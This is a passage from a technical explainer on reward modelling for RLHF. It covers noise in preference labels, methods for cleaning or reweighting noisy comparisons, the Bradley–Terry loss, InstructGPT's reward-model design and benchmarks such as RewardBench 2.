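In the 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues made several changes to prevent this. They did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions, and gave labellers paid training with immediate feedback on some answers. Before seeing the original post, each labeller wrote down what they understood from each summary, which revealed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers, and it dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of summaries, labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while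 the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The researchers' agreement with each other rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Some of their earlier disagreement must have come from oversights or different readings of the task, which discussion can resolve. But discussion can also persuade people to adopt a colleague's opinion, so the 95% doesn't show how often they were right.

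### What published noise rates measure

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in five public datasets. SHP, in the last row of the table, uses preferences expressed by Reddit users.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
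| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, an open-source library for finding suspect labels, and each rate is the number of flagged samples divided by the total. Cleanlab needs a classifier that predicts each sample's label without having trained on that sample. For each label, it sets a threshold equal to the classifier's average confidence in that label over the samples that carry it. It then flags a sample if the classifier's confidence in a different label exceeds that label's threshold. Pan and colleagues do not describe the classifier or report that people checked the flagged samples.

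The rates therefore measure how often a label disagrees with another model's prediction. Some flagged labels are surely wrong, but others may be correct labels on difficult samples. The classifier will also miss errors that follow a consistent pattern, because it can learn the pattern. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so a consistent bias in GPT-4's judgements would add little to the 6.09%.

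The figure for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, may also include correct labels counted as errors. Pan and colleagues work with labels on single responses, and their 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons in the public data, which suggests that they split each comparison into two samples, one marked preferred and the other rejected. But whether a response wins depends on the response it is compared with. A decent answer can lose to an excellent one, and a poor answer can beat a terrible one, so a classifier that sees one response at a time may mark both labels as wrong even when the labeller was right. SHP's rate of nearly half is about what one would expect if the classifier could hardly tell winners from losers.

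HelpSteer's annotators scored each response separately, so its labels suit this kind of check. HelpSteer may well be cleaner than HH-RLHF, given its trained annotators and repeated reviews, but the gap between 3.58% and 38.97% probably reflects the type of label as well as the care taken in labelling.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which gives a different estimate of the error rate. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the workers' labels would be wrong. If both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong about 24% of the time. If the two groups wanted different things, the disagreement would be weak evidence of error. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Anthropic did not find this agreement to be a reliable guide to the overall quality of a conversation.

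### What a second and third label buy

Repeated labelling is the oldest remedy for mistakes. Its value can be worked out from the agreement rate under simple assumptions. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and therefore p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives p = 83.6%. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 92.8%.

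A developer can get the same accuracy as a majority vote of three labellers for less money by calling the third labeller only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree, a third vote can't change the majority. They disagree on 27.4% of pairs, so each pair needs an average of 2.27 labels.

| Plan | Labels per pair | Pairs labelled correctly | Cost of 1,000 pairs at $1 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
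| One label | 1 | 83.6% | $1,000 |
| Two labels, and a third if they disagree | 2.27 | 92.8% | $2,274 |
| Three labels | 3 | 92.8% | $3,000 |

For 1,000 pairs, the plan with an occasional third label uses 1,274 extra labels to correct about 92 errors, or roughly 14 labels per error. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that contractors comparing researched answers to questions agreed with each other 73% of the time and took about ten minutes per comparison. At that speed, correcting one error this way would take over two hours of labour.

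These calculations assume that every pair is equally hard, all labellers are equally good and they make mistakes independently. Data from Stiennon and colleagues can be used to test these assumptions. Their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On comparisons with several labels, taking the most common of three answers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Under these assumptions, if the researchers made mistakes as often as the labellers, the expected figure would be about 78%.

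Two labellers would also agree 72% of the time if everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the other 56%. In that case, a majority of three would agree with a researcher no more often than a single labeller does. The measured gain of five points is evidence against this extreme case, but it doesn't prove that the disagreements were mistakes, because a sincere five-to-one split in preferences would produce the same gain.

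Extra labels help little on contested pairs. If 60% of people prefer response A, a single label favours A 60% of the time and a majority of three does so 65% of the time. The first two labellers disagree on 48% of such pairs, so a plan that adds a third label after a disagreement spends more on them than on clear ones. A dataset that keeps only the majority verdict also loses the minority preference. Repeated labels also do little to correct shortcuts that labellers share, since three labellers who all reward copying will all choose the copied summary.

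OpenAI collected only one label for most InstructGPT comparisons because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues usually did the same so they could label as many pairs as possible.

### How much random noise a reward model can absorb

Random labelling errors bring a reward model's predictions closer to even odds, but they don't reverse the order of the responses as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Suppose 90% of people would choose response A over response B, and one label in five is flipped at random. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the recorded comparisons. A reward model fitted to these records will score A about 1.05 points above B, compared with 2.20 points if the data were clean. The errors also make each label less informative, so the model needs more labels to learn the order.

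When A's lead in reward is smaller, optimisation favours A less strongly. In the earlier KL penalty example, where the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β is 1, the best policy would produce A 90% of the time with the clean reward model and 74% with the noisy one. Lowering β with the noisy model would roughly undo the difference.

This reasoning fails if the errors depend on the content, for instance if labellers choose the wrong response mainly when it is the longer one.

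In Driss and colleagues' experiments, a reward model trained on Arena votes got worse after they added votes from suspected bots, especially when those votes made up a larger share of the data.

Pan and colleagues added noise to three datasets that they treated as clean: HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They reduced each dataset's ratings to high or low, flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. They then trained a small network to predict the labels from the internal representations of an existing reward model. They measured its performance with R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse.

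Ordinary training on the flipped labels gave an R² of 0.642 on PKU-SafeRLHF, 0.395 on UltraFeedback and 0.087 on HelpSteer. Pan and colleagues do not report results for ordinary training on unflipped labels in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall came from the noise and how much from the difficulty of the task.

### Removing or flipping suspect comparisons

The cheapest way to clean a dataset is to leave out the labels that look doubtful. Stiennon and colleagues recorded each labeller's confidence on a nine-point scale and estimated the level above which each person's labels would match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. They used only these high-confidence labels to choose between reward models. In training, low-confidence labels helped less than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding labellers with poor agreement rates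 didn't help either. The researchers found that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. They considered their data fairly high quality, so a dataset with many labels from bots might give a different result.

Filters can introduce biases of their own. Driss and colleagues tested methods that estimate how much each training example helps on a target task and keep only the most helpful. When these methods kept a small share of the data, they tended to select longer responses. A reward model trained on that data could learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

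Developers can find suspect comparisons with an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on different subsets of the data or from different starting points. Each model scores both responses in a comparison, and developers average the differences between the two scores. If the response that lost scores much higher on average, the label is suspect, and developers can drop the comparison or swap the winner and loser. This takes several training runs but no human time.

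Swapping flagged labels reduces errors only if more than half of them are wrong. If 40% are wrong, for example, swapping leaves 60% wrong. The models that flag the labels were also trained on them. If most labellers reward copying, an ensemble will tend to flag the labels of the few who chose the better original summary, and swapping those labels would extend the preference for copying to the whole dataset.

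In experiments by Pan and colleagues, a related method called co-teaching improved slightly on ordinary training. It trains two networks side by side, and each chooses examples for the other that fit its own current predictions well. Their own method, SelectiveRM, did better. It matches each label to the model's predictions for responses with similar meanings, and gives each match a penalty that grows with the difference in meaning and the disagreement over the label. It leaves a fixed share of the data unmatched, the part with the highest penalties, and ignores it in the training step. The table gives R² on the clean test labels after 20% of the training labels had been flipped.

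| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

SelectiveRM was also fairly robust to increasing noise. When the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 20%, its R² fell from 0.791 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.474 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback. On HelpSteer it fell further, from 0.376 to 0.308.

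The method works best when the share of data it leaves out is close to the true share of wrong labels, which a developer with real data doesn't know. Pan and colleagues use Cleanlab's estimate. On HH-RLHF, this would mean ignoring nearly 39% of the data based on an estimate that may largely reflect how the labels were split up. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method depends on clean labels being more consistent than noisy ones, so it could fail if the errors follow a regular pattern.

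### Relabelling with a model and checking with people

A language model can relabel a whole dataset for a small fraction of what human annotators cost. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) gives costs for labelling existing benchmark data, not preference pairs. The team paid $572 for 1,200 crowdworker annotations, about 48 cents each, and needed around five rounds of annotation and review. Running one prompt through GPT-4 cost about $4.50 and took eight minutes. The team estimated that models were 100 to 1,000 times more cost-effective than people.

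A large set of cheaper, model-generated labels can train a worse reward model than a smaller set of human labels. In one experiment, Driss and colleagues trained reward models on 45,000 human votes from Arena, on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash, and on both together. When all examples were weighted equally, the human votes alone gave the best result, followed by the mixture and then the Gemini labels alone.

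A more cautious approach is to use the model to decide which labels people should check. Suppose a model judges 100,000 comparisons at a cent each, costing $1,000. If it disagrees with a quarter of the labels, people can recheck those 25,000 pairs for $25,000 at a dollar each, whereas a second human label on every pair would cost $100,000. This method will miss any error that the labeller and the model share, such as a preference for longer answers.

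Skywork's reward-model team combined human judgements, which would have cost at most about $82,000 at the team's own prices, with machine labelling on a much larger scale. Its results suggest that a modest amount of careful human work can make a very large machine-processed dataset more useful, although the evidence comes from the team's account of its own system.

### Correcting a large noisy set with a small clean one

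*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to learn where the errors in a larger set are likely to be. Earlier methods often assumed that every label was equally likely to be wrong. But labellers seldom misjudge a response that gets a requested meeting time wrong, and they may well disagree about whether an upset user needs practical help or sympathy.

CleanRM uses a small network to estimate two error rates for each response from the text. The first, μ, is the chance that a good response was marked bad, and the second, ν, is the chance that a bad response was marked good. The method uses these estimates to infer the likely true labels from the noisy ones, then adjusts the estimates until the inferred labels match as closely as possible the clean labels on responses of similar meaning.

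The reward model then trains with a corrected loss. If ℓ₁ is the ordinary loss for a response marked good and ℓ₀ is the loss it would have if marked bad, the corrected loss for a response marked good is

((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

If both error rates are 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33ℓ₁ − 0.33ℓ₀ for a response marked good and 1.33ℓ₀ − 0.33ℓ₁ for one marked bad, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the uncorrected losses for the labels good and bad. A response that is really good is marked correctly 80% of the time, so its corrected loss averages 0.8 × (1.33ℓ₁ − 0.33ℓ₀) + 0.2 × (1.33ℓ₀ − 0.33ℓ₁), which is ℓ₁. On average the errors cancel and the model learns as if the labels were clean, but only if the estimated error rates are correct.

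Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on the same three datasets. They set aside 5% of the original training labels as the clean set and flipped labels in the rest with a probability that depended on the response.

| Training method | HelpSteer (R²) | UltraFeedback (R²) | PKU-SafeRLHF (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
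| CleanRM, with 5% clean labels | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM's R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100 when a single error rate for the whole dataset replaced the separate rates. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which labels were more likely to be wrong. The gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, which is 3% of the data. With only 5% of labels flipped, extra clean labels made almost no difference.

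The method needs trustworthy labels for a small part of the data. For 100,000 samples, the clean set would hold 5,000. Having five people judge each one at a dollar per judgement would cost $25,000, compared with about $127,000 for adding a second label to every sample and a third where needed. In the experiments that measured the gains, the "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones, which may contain errors. The method works with labels on single responses, and Pan and colleagues say they have yet to extend it to comparisons.

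The weighting method of Driss and colleagues also relies on a small trusted set, but it does not estimate error rates. They first give every training example a weight of one and train a reward model. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the finished model's loss on the trusted set, and raise or lower the weights accordingly. An example can lose weight because its label is wrong or because it has little to do with the target task.

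On science, mathematics and coding questions, weighting the training examples reduced the reward model's test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that gives every pair even odds has a loss of 0.693, so the model trained without weighting had learned very little about these subjects from general Arena votes. In a separate comparison, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best method that kept only selected examples. When the training data included votes from suspected bots, weighting recovered the lost performance in almost every case.

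Weighting takes more computing than filtering because the model has to train several times. It gave the best results for the computing it used after at least four complete runs. Developers can reduce the computing by learning the weights with a small model, since weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved reward models of up to 7 billion. Driss and colleagues trained a simple rule that predicts an example's weight from its text, and it worked on examples outside its training data.

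### Losses that allow for doubt

A standard reward model treats every comparison as certain. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner's score and the loser's grows, even if the labeller had almost no preference. Developers can change this without removing any data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to use the strength of a preference when labellers have recorded it.

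With soft labels, the developer assigns each grade of preference a probability that the preferred response is better. One scheme assigns 0.95 to "significantly better", 0.65 to "negligibly better", and 0.85 and 0.75 to the two grades in between. The loss for a pair is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the assigned one. This happens when the preferred response scores about 2.9 points higher for a label of 0.95, and about 0.6 points higher for 0.65. If a slight preference is mistaken, it therefore moves the scores much less than a hard label could.

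Another method multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, for instance by 3, 2 or 1, so that strong preferences count for more. Meta required extra gaps between scores, called margins. These don't protect against doubtful labels, because a "negligibly better" verdict has a margin of zero and trains the model exactly like a standard comparison.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand. They instead learn the thresholds between the grades from the data, along with the reward model. On held-out data, their method predicted the strength of preferences to within one grade about 85% of the time. They report that it matched or beat the hand-set methods on benchmarks.

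Soft-label losses are easy to add once labellers record how strongly they prefer a response. They can't detect a wrong label that someone gave with confidence, so they mainly help with close calls. If each pair has several votes, developers can use the share of votes as the soft label. A two-to-one split then becomes a target of about 0.67, so the minority vote still affects training.

### From a noisy reward model to the policy

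Reward-model errors matter most if they reach the finished model. In both of their papers, Pan and colleagues trained policies against reward models fitted to noisy PKU-SafeRLHF labels. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that serves the same purpose as PPO. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged whether the policies gave safe answers to three sets of adversarial prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful help. The table gives the share of safe answers.

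| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reward model | 72.7% | 21.7% | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM | 74.5% | 26.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward model | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |

SelectiveRM improved results by two to five points, and by one to four on another model, LLaMA2-7B. CleanRM improved them much more, raising the share of safe answers on LLaMA3.1-8B by 11 to 18 points.

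These results show that the choice of training method for the reward model can affect the policy trained against it. Neither comparison includes a policy trained against a reward model trained on clean labels, so the results don't show how much damage the noise did. The tables give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may just be variation between training runs. The policies in the SelectiveRM experiment trained for only 20 steps. A longer run would give them more opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which could increase the harm from noise.

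### Cleaning compared with buying more data

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on better labels for existing pairs or on new pairs. If labelling mistakes are independent, these options can be compared by how much information the labels provide about which response is better. A perfect label provides one bit, a label that is right 83.6% of the time provides about 0.36 bits, and a majority of three such labels, which is right 92.8% of the time, provides about 0.63 bits.

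With 1,000 labels, a developer can label 1,000 pairs once and get about 356 bits of information, or label about 440 pairs twice, adding a third label where the first two disagree, and get about 276. If pairs cost nothing to produce, single labels are therefore the better purchase, which fits how OpenAI's teams spent their money. Repeated labels provide more information per dollar once a prompt and its responses cost more than about two thirds of the price of a label, which could easily happen if specialists have to write the prompts.

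The calculation covers only random mistakes on pairs that have a right answer. Shortcuts need a different treatment, since more data from the same labellers under the same instructions will also contain more of the shortcut. In 2019 OpenAI suggested changing the task so that labellers describe what is wrong with a summary or correct it, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

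Accurate labels matter more in the small datasets that developers use to check everything else. Driss and colleagues tested this by dividing a fixed number of good comparisons on science, mathematics and coding between training data and the trusted set that guides the weights. For every total they tried, test loss was lowest when they kept 250 comparisons as the trusted set and trained on the rest.

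## Training the reward model

Once developers have collected and checked their comparisons, they can train the reward model on them.

### From next-token probabilities to one score

A language model builds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token it reads. Its last layer normally turns the vector at the current position into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these numbers set the probabilities of the next token. A reward model replaces this layer with one that multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a single number.

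The score comes from the vector at the last token of the response, usually an end-of-text marker. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last vector can reflect the whole prompt and response. According to Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of an online course that accompanies his book, this is the most common design.

The other layers keep their weights from earlier training, so the reward model starts with a good knowledge of language and the world. The new layer is untrained, so its scores are meaningless until the model is trained on the labellers' choices.

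### The Bradley–Terry loss

A comparison records which response won but gives neither response a score, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They give each item a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

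A neural network's output can be negative, so developers treat the score r as the logarithm of the strength, which makes p equal to exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability, averaged over all comparisons. The loss for one comparison is

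loss = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.2. The strengths are 3.32 and 1.22, so the probability that A wins is 3.32 / 4.54, or 0.731. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.731, which is 0.313. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −ln 0.269, which is 1.313. The two losses differ by 1, the gap between the scores, so the loss for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence.

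Under this loss, each comparison pulls the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the winner.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted probability that the winner wins | Loss | Pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

If people choose A over B 73.1% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 1. At that gap it is 0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313, or about 0.58. A gap of 3 would lower the loss on the comparisons that A won but raise it much more on those that B won, so the average would rise to about 0.86. With enough data, the gap therefore settles at the value that matches how often people prefer A.

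The formula places all the responses to a prompt on a single scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is 1, so A scores 2 points above C and the model has to predict that A beats C 88% of the time. But people might tend to prefer a short answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the short one, and no set of scores can represent that cycle. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

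### Why scores have no absolute zero

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.2 and 5.2. The gap is still 1, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same is true if the added number differs from prompt to prompt, because every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Training therefore determines the differences between scores for the same prompt, but not their overall level.

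A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it could give 1.2 to an excellent poem and 3.0 to a poor answer about tax law without conflicting with any of them. Ranking several poems for the same prompt by score is safe, but keeping every response that scores above 2, whatever its prompt, is less safe because some prompts may have higher scores regardless of response quality. For two responses to the same prompt, the gap between their scores determines the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. If the scores differ by 1, doubling both raises that probability from 73% to 88%.

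Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. A positive score then meant, roughly, that a response scored above a typical demonstration. The shift doesn't affect which policy is best, because it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount.

### InstructGPT's reward model

Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable. This mattered because the researchers also used a copy of the reward model as the starting point for PPO's value function, a network that estimates the reward a response will receive. Running a reward model and a value function of that size would also have greatly increased the computing needed. In early experiments,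 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably at a wide range of settings and led to equally strong policies.

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 comparisons. At first the team shuffled all the comparisons together and trained on them one by one. Each response was then used in up to eight updates during a single pass through the data, and the model overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

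The team solved this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training example. The model scores each of the nine responses once and computes the 36 losses from those scores, whereas processing each pair separately would mean scoring 72 texts. The loss for the example is the average over its pairs, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than one with four. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved substantially.

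Another way to use a ranking is to predict the whole order. The Plackett–Luce model, which Lambert says the developers of the open Starling models used, gives the probability of an order as a product. The first factor is the top response's share of the total strength, the second is the runner-up's share of what remains, and so on. For scores of 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, the probability that labellers rank the responses in that order is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.486. With two responses, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

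Even with the pairs grouped, InstructGPT's reward model quickly overfitted when trained on the data more than once, so the team stopped after one pass. A single pass became standard practice, but it doesn't suit every dataset. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models to test a new benchmark, and eight of their best eighteen had been trained for two passes. Larger models did modestly better. The best reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B scored 76.1% on the benchmark, compared with 72.8% for the best one built on the 8-billion-parameter version.

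The choice of starting model can matter more than its size. Malik and colleagues found that their reward models built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is good at mathematics, did better on that subject than those built from models ten times larger.

### Predicting labellers the model has not seen

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned the preferences of particular labellers. They split the labellers into five groups with about the same amount of data, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, rotating until each group had been the test group. They did this with three random seeds. The models correctly predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices made by the groups they were trained on and 69.6% (±0.9) of those made by the unseen group. These figures follow the main text. The appendix swaps them, but it would be strange if the models predicted unseen labellers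 better.

The loss of about three points is small, though the unseen groups were again contractors whom OpenAI had hired in the same way.

Labellers sometimes disagree, so even a perfect reward model would get some comparisons wrong. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the best possible accuracy on similar comparisons is between 72.6% and 83.6%. It is 72.6% if labellers agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and 83.6% if every pair divides them in the same proportion. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether InstructGPT's reward model, which was 72.4% accurate, was close to the best possible or about 11 points below it.

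### Learning how strong a preference is

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner of each comparison. When labellers also record how much better the winner was, developers can add margins, weights or soft labels, which they set by hand. Lambert notes that Meta used margins for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between grades instead, using ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories. They tested it on NVIDIA's data, where grades run from −3, when the second response is much better, to +3, when the first is. Six thresholds divide the possible differences between the two responses' scores into seven intervals, one for each grade. If s is the first response's score minus the second's, the probability that a labeller gives grade k or lower is σ(t − s), where t is the threshold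 just above grade k.

For example, suppose the thresholds have the made-up values −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the first response scores 1 point higher than the second. The model then predicts a grade of +3 about 12% of the time, +2 about 26%, +1 about 24% and 0 about 20%. Grades that favour the second response make up the remaining 18%. If the recorded grade was +3, training widens the score gap or lowers the top threshold.

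With symmetric thresholds, the method gave the best average in seven of twelve combinations of base model, training data and benchmark. Another version of the method was best in one more, and simpler methods were best in the remaining four, including three of the four combinations built on the Mistral model. Afsharrad and colleagues report 85% accuracy within one grade on validation data. On a test set of 448 comparisons it was 72.5%, compared with 48.7% for the best of the older methods, for which they had fitted thresholds after training.

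The ordinal model's mistakes were also less serious. On one benchmark it ranked 282 pairs wrongly, against 433 for a standard reward model, and its average score gap in the wrong direction was 0.50, against 3.83. Part of that difference may come from the method's penalty on large thresholds, which tends to keep all the scores on a smaller scale. A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by the typical size of its score gaps.

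### Scoring several qualities or single steps

If labellers rate each response on several attributes, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer data, developers can give the reward model one output per attribute and train each output to predict that attribute's rating. The usual loss is the squared error. If a labeller gave 3 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence, and the model predicted 3.5 and 2, the loss would be 0.25 + 4 = 4.25.

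Reinforcement learning needs one number, so developers combine the outputs, for instance as 0.8 times helpfulness plus 0.2 times coherence. They can change the balance later without collecting new labels. Ratings also give the scores a zero that means the same for every prompt, which comparisons can't do. But absolute ratings are inconsistent, and developers have to choose the weights, whereas each labeller makes that decision when giving a single overall preference.

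For mathematics and code, developers can often check whether an answer is right. Lambert describes two kinds of reward model that use such checks. An outcome reward model learns from single responses marked correct or incorrect, rather than from pairs, and gives a probability of correctness at every token. A process reward model scores each reasoning step as incorrect, neutral or correct. It can show where a solution went wrong, but somebody has to label the steps. Some papers also use "outcome reward model" for a Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of right and wrong answers.

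### Reward models that write before they score

A language model that judges responses in words, as in AI feedback, can also supply the reward. It writes an explanation, then gives a rating or picks the better response, and a program extracts that result from the text. Researchers call such a model a generative reward model or an LLM judge. It may be a general-purpose model given instructions for judging, or one trained further on preference data.

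Writing an explanation before the verdict lets the judge work through a calculation or check a list of requirements, which a standard reward model has to do in a single reading. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% on mathematics as a judge, while the best conventional reward model scored 77.6%. People can also read the explanation when a verdict looks odd, although it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

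A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, gave judges pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, taken from five tests whose answers a program can check. Claude 3.5 picked the correct response 68% of the time with one set of instructions and 59% with another. Judging also takes more compute, because a judge may write hundreds of tokens, while a standard reward model only reads the responses. Frick and colleagues compared standard reward models on sets of 32 responses but gave the judges pairs, since judges can't easily handle 32 responses at a time.

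A rubric splits the judgement into items that a judge can check one by one. Suppose a user asks for an email that declines a meeting, suggests another date and stays under 100 words. The rubric might give three points for declining, two for a new date, one for length and one for courtesy. A polite 120-word reply that declines and suggests a new date earns six of the seven points, or 0.86. Each item is easier to judge than which of two emails is better, and the item scores show what a reply is missing.

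Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of work, so developers often have a model draft them. A response also gets no credit for qualities the rubric leaves out, so an email that meets all four requirements could still be clumsy. The approach can work well, though. Two versions of Contextual AI's LMUnit, which checks responses against tests written in ordinary language, came second and third on Malik and colleagues' benchmark.

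### Benchmarks for reward models

The simplest way to evaluate a reward model is to measure its accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. This accuracy is weak evidence of how the model will do on other kinds of prompt, and disagreement among labellers limits how high it can go. Benchmark designers avoid that limit by using pairs in which one response is clearly better.

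RewardBench, which Lambert and others released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt comes with one good and one bad response, so a model that guesses picks the good one about half the time. Some pairs contrast correct code with buggy code, and others test whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a request calls for one.

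RM-Bench, another 2024 benchmark, tests whether style distracts a reward model from content. In its hard cases, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. Afsharrad and colleagues ran 36 reward models on it, and all but two scored below 50% on the hard cases. On the easy cases, where the better answer also has the more attractive style, the models scored between 69% and 91%.

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench, and models scored about 20 points lower on it. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people typed to a chatbot. Each prompt outside the Ties group has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers checked that the prompts did not overlap with twenty common tests of language models.

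The table shows the best overall scorer, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork's V2 series, next to Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do | Skywork V2, 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer the answer without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Notice whether an answer obeys a rule such as "don't use the letter u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
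| Mathematics | 183 | Prefer the correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Recognise when a model should comply or refuse | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer the answer that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The Ties prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. To do well, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every incorrect one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers' scores. A model that gave "red" 4, "green" 1 and "brown" 0 would rank both correct answers above the incorrect one, but a policy trained on those scores would learn to answer "red" nearly every time.

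The best conventional reward models and judges score similarly. LMUnit's two versions scored 82.1% and 80.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth. Judges did better here than Lambert's summary would suggest, as he says they tend to do worse than trained reward models on such benchmarks. Malik and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction with each judge and kept the better result, which may have raised the judges' scores a little. The general-purpose judges they tested date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

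A reward model can also score well because its developers tuned it to the benchmark. For models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the original RewardBench matched scores on the new benchmark fairly well. The match was weaker for other developers' models, which the researchers take as a sign that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark.

### Whether benchmark scores predict a better policy

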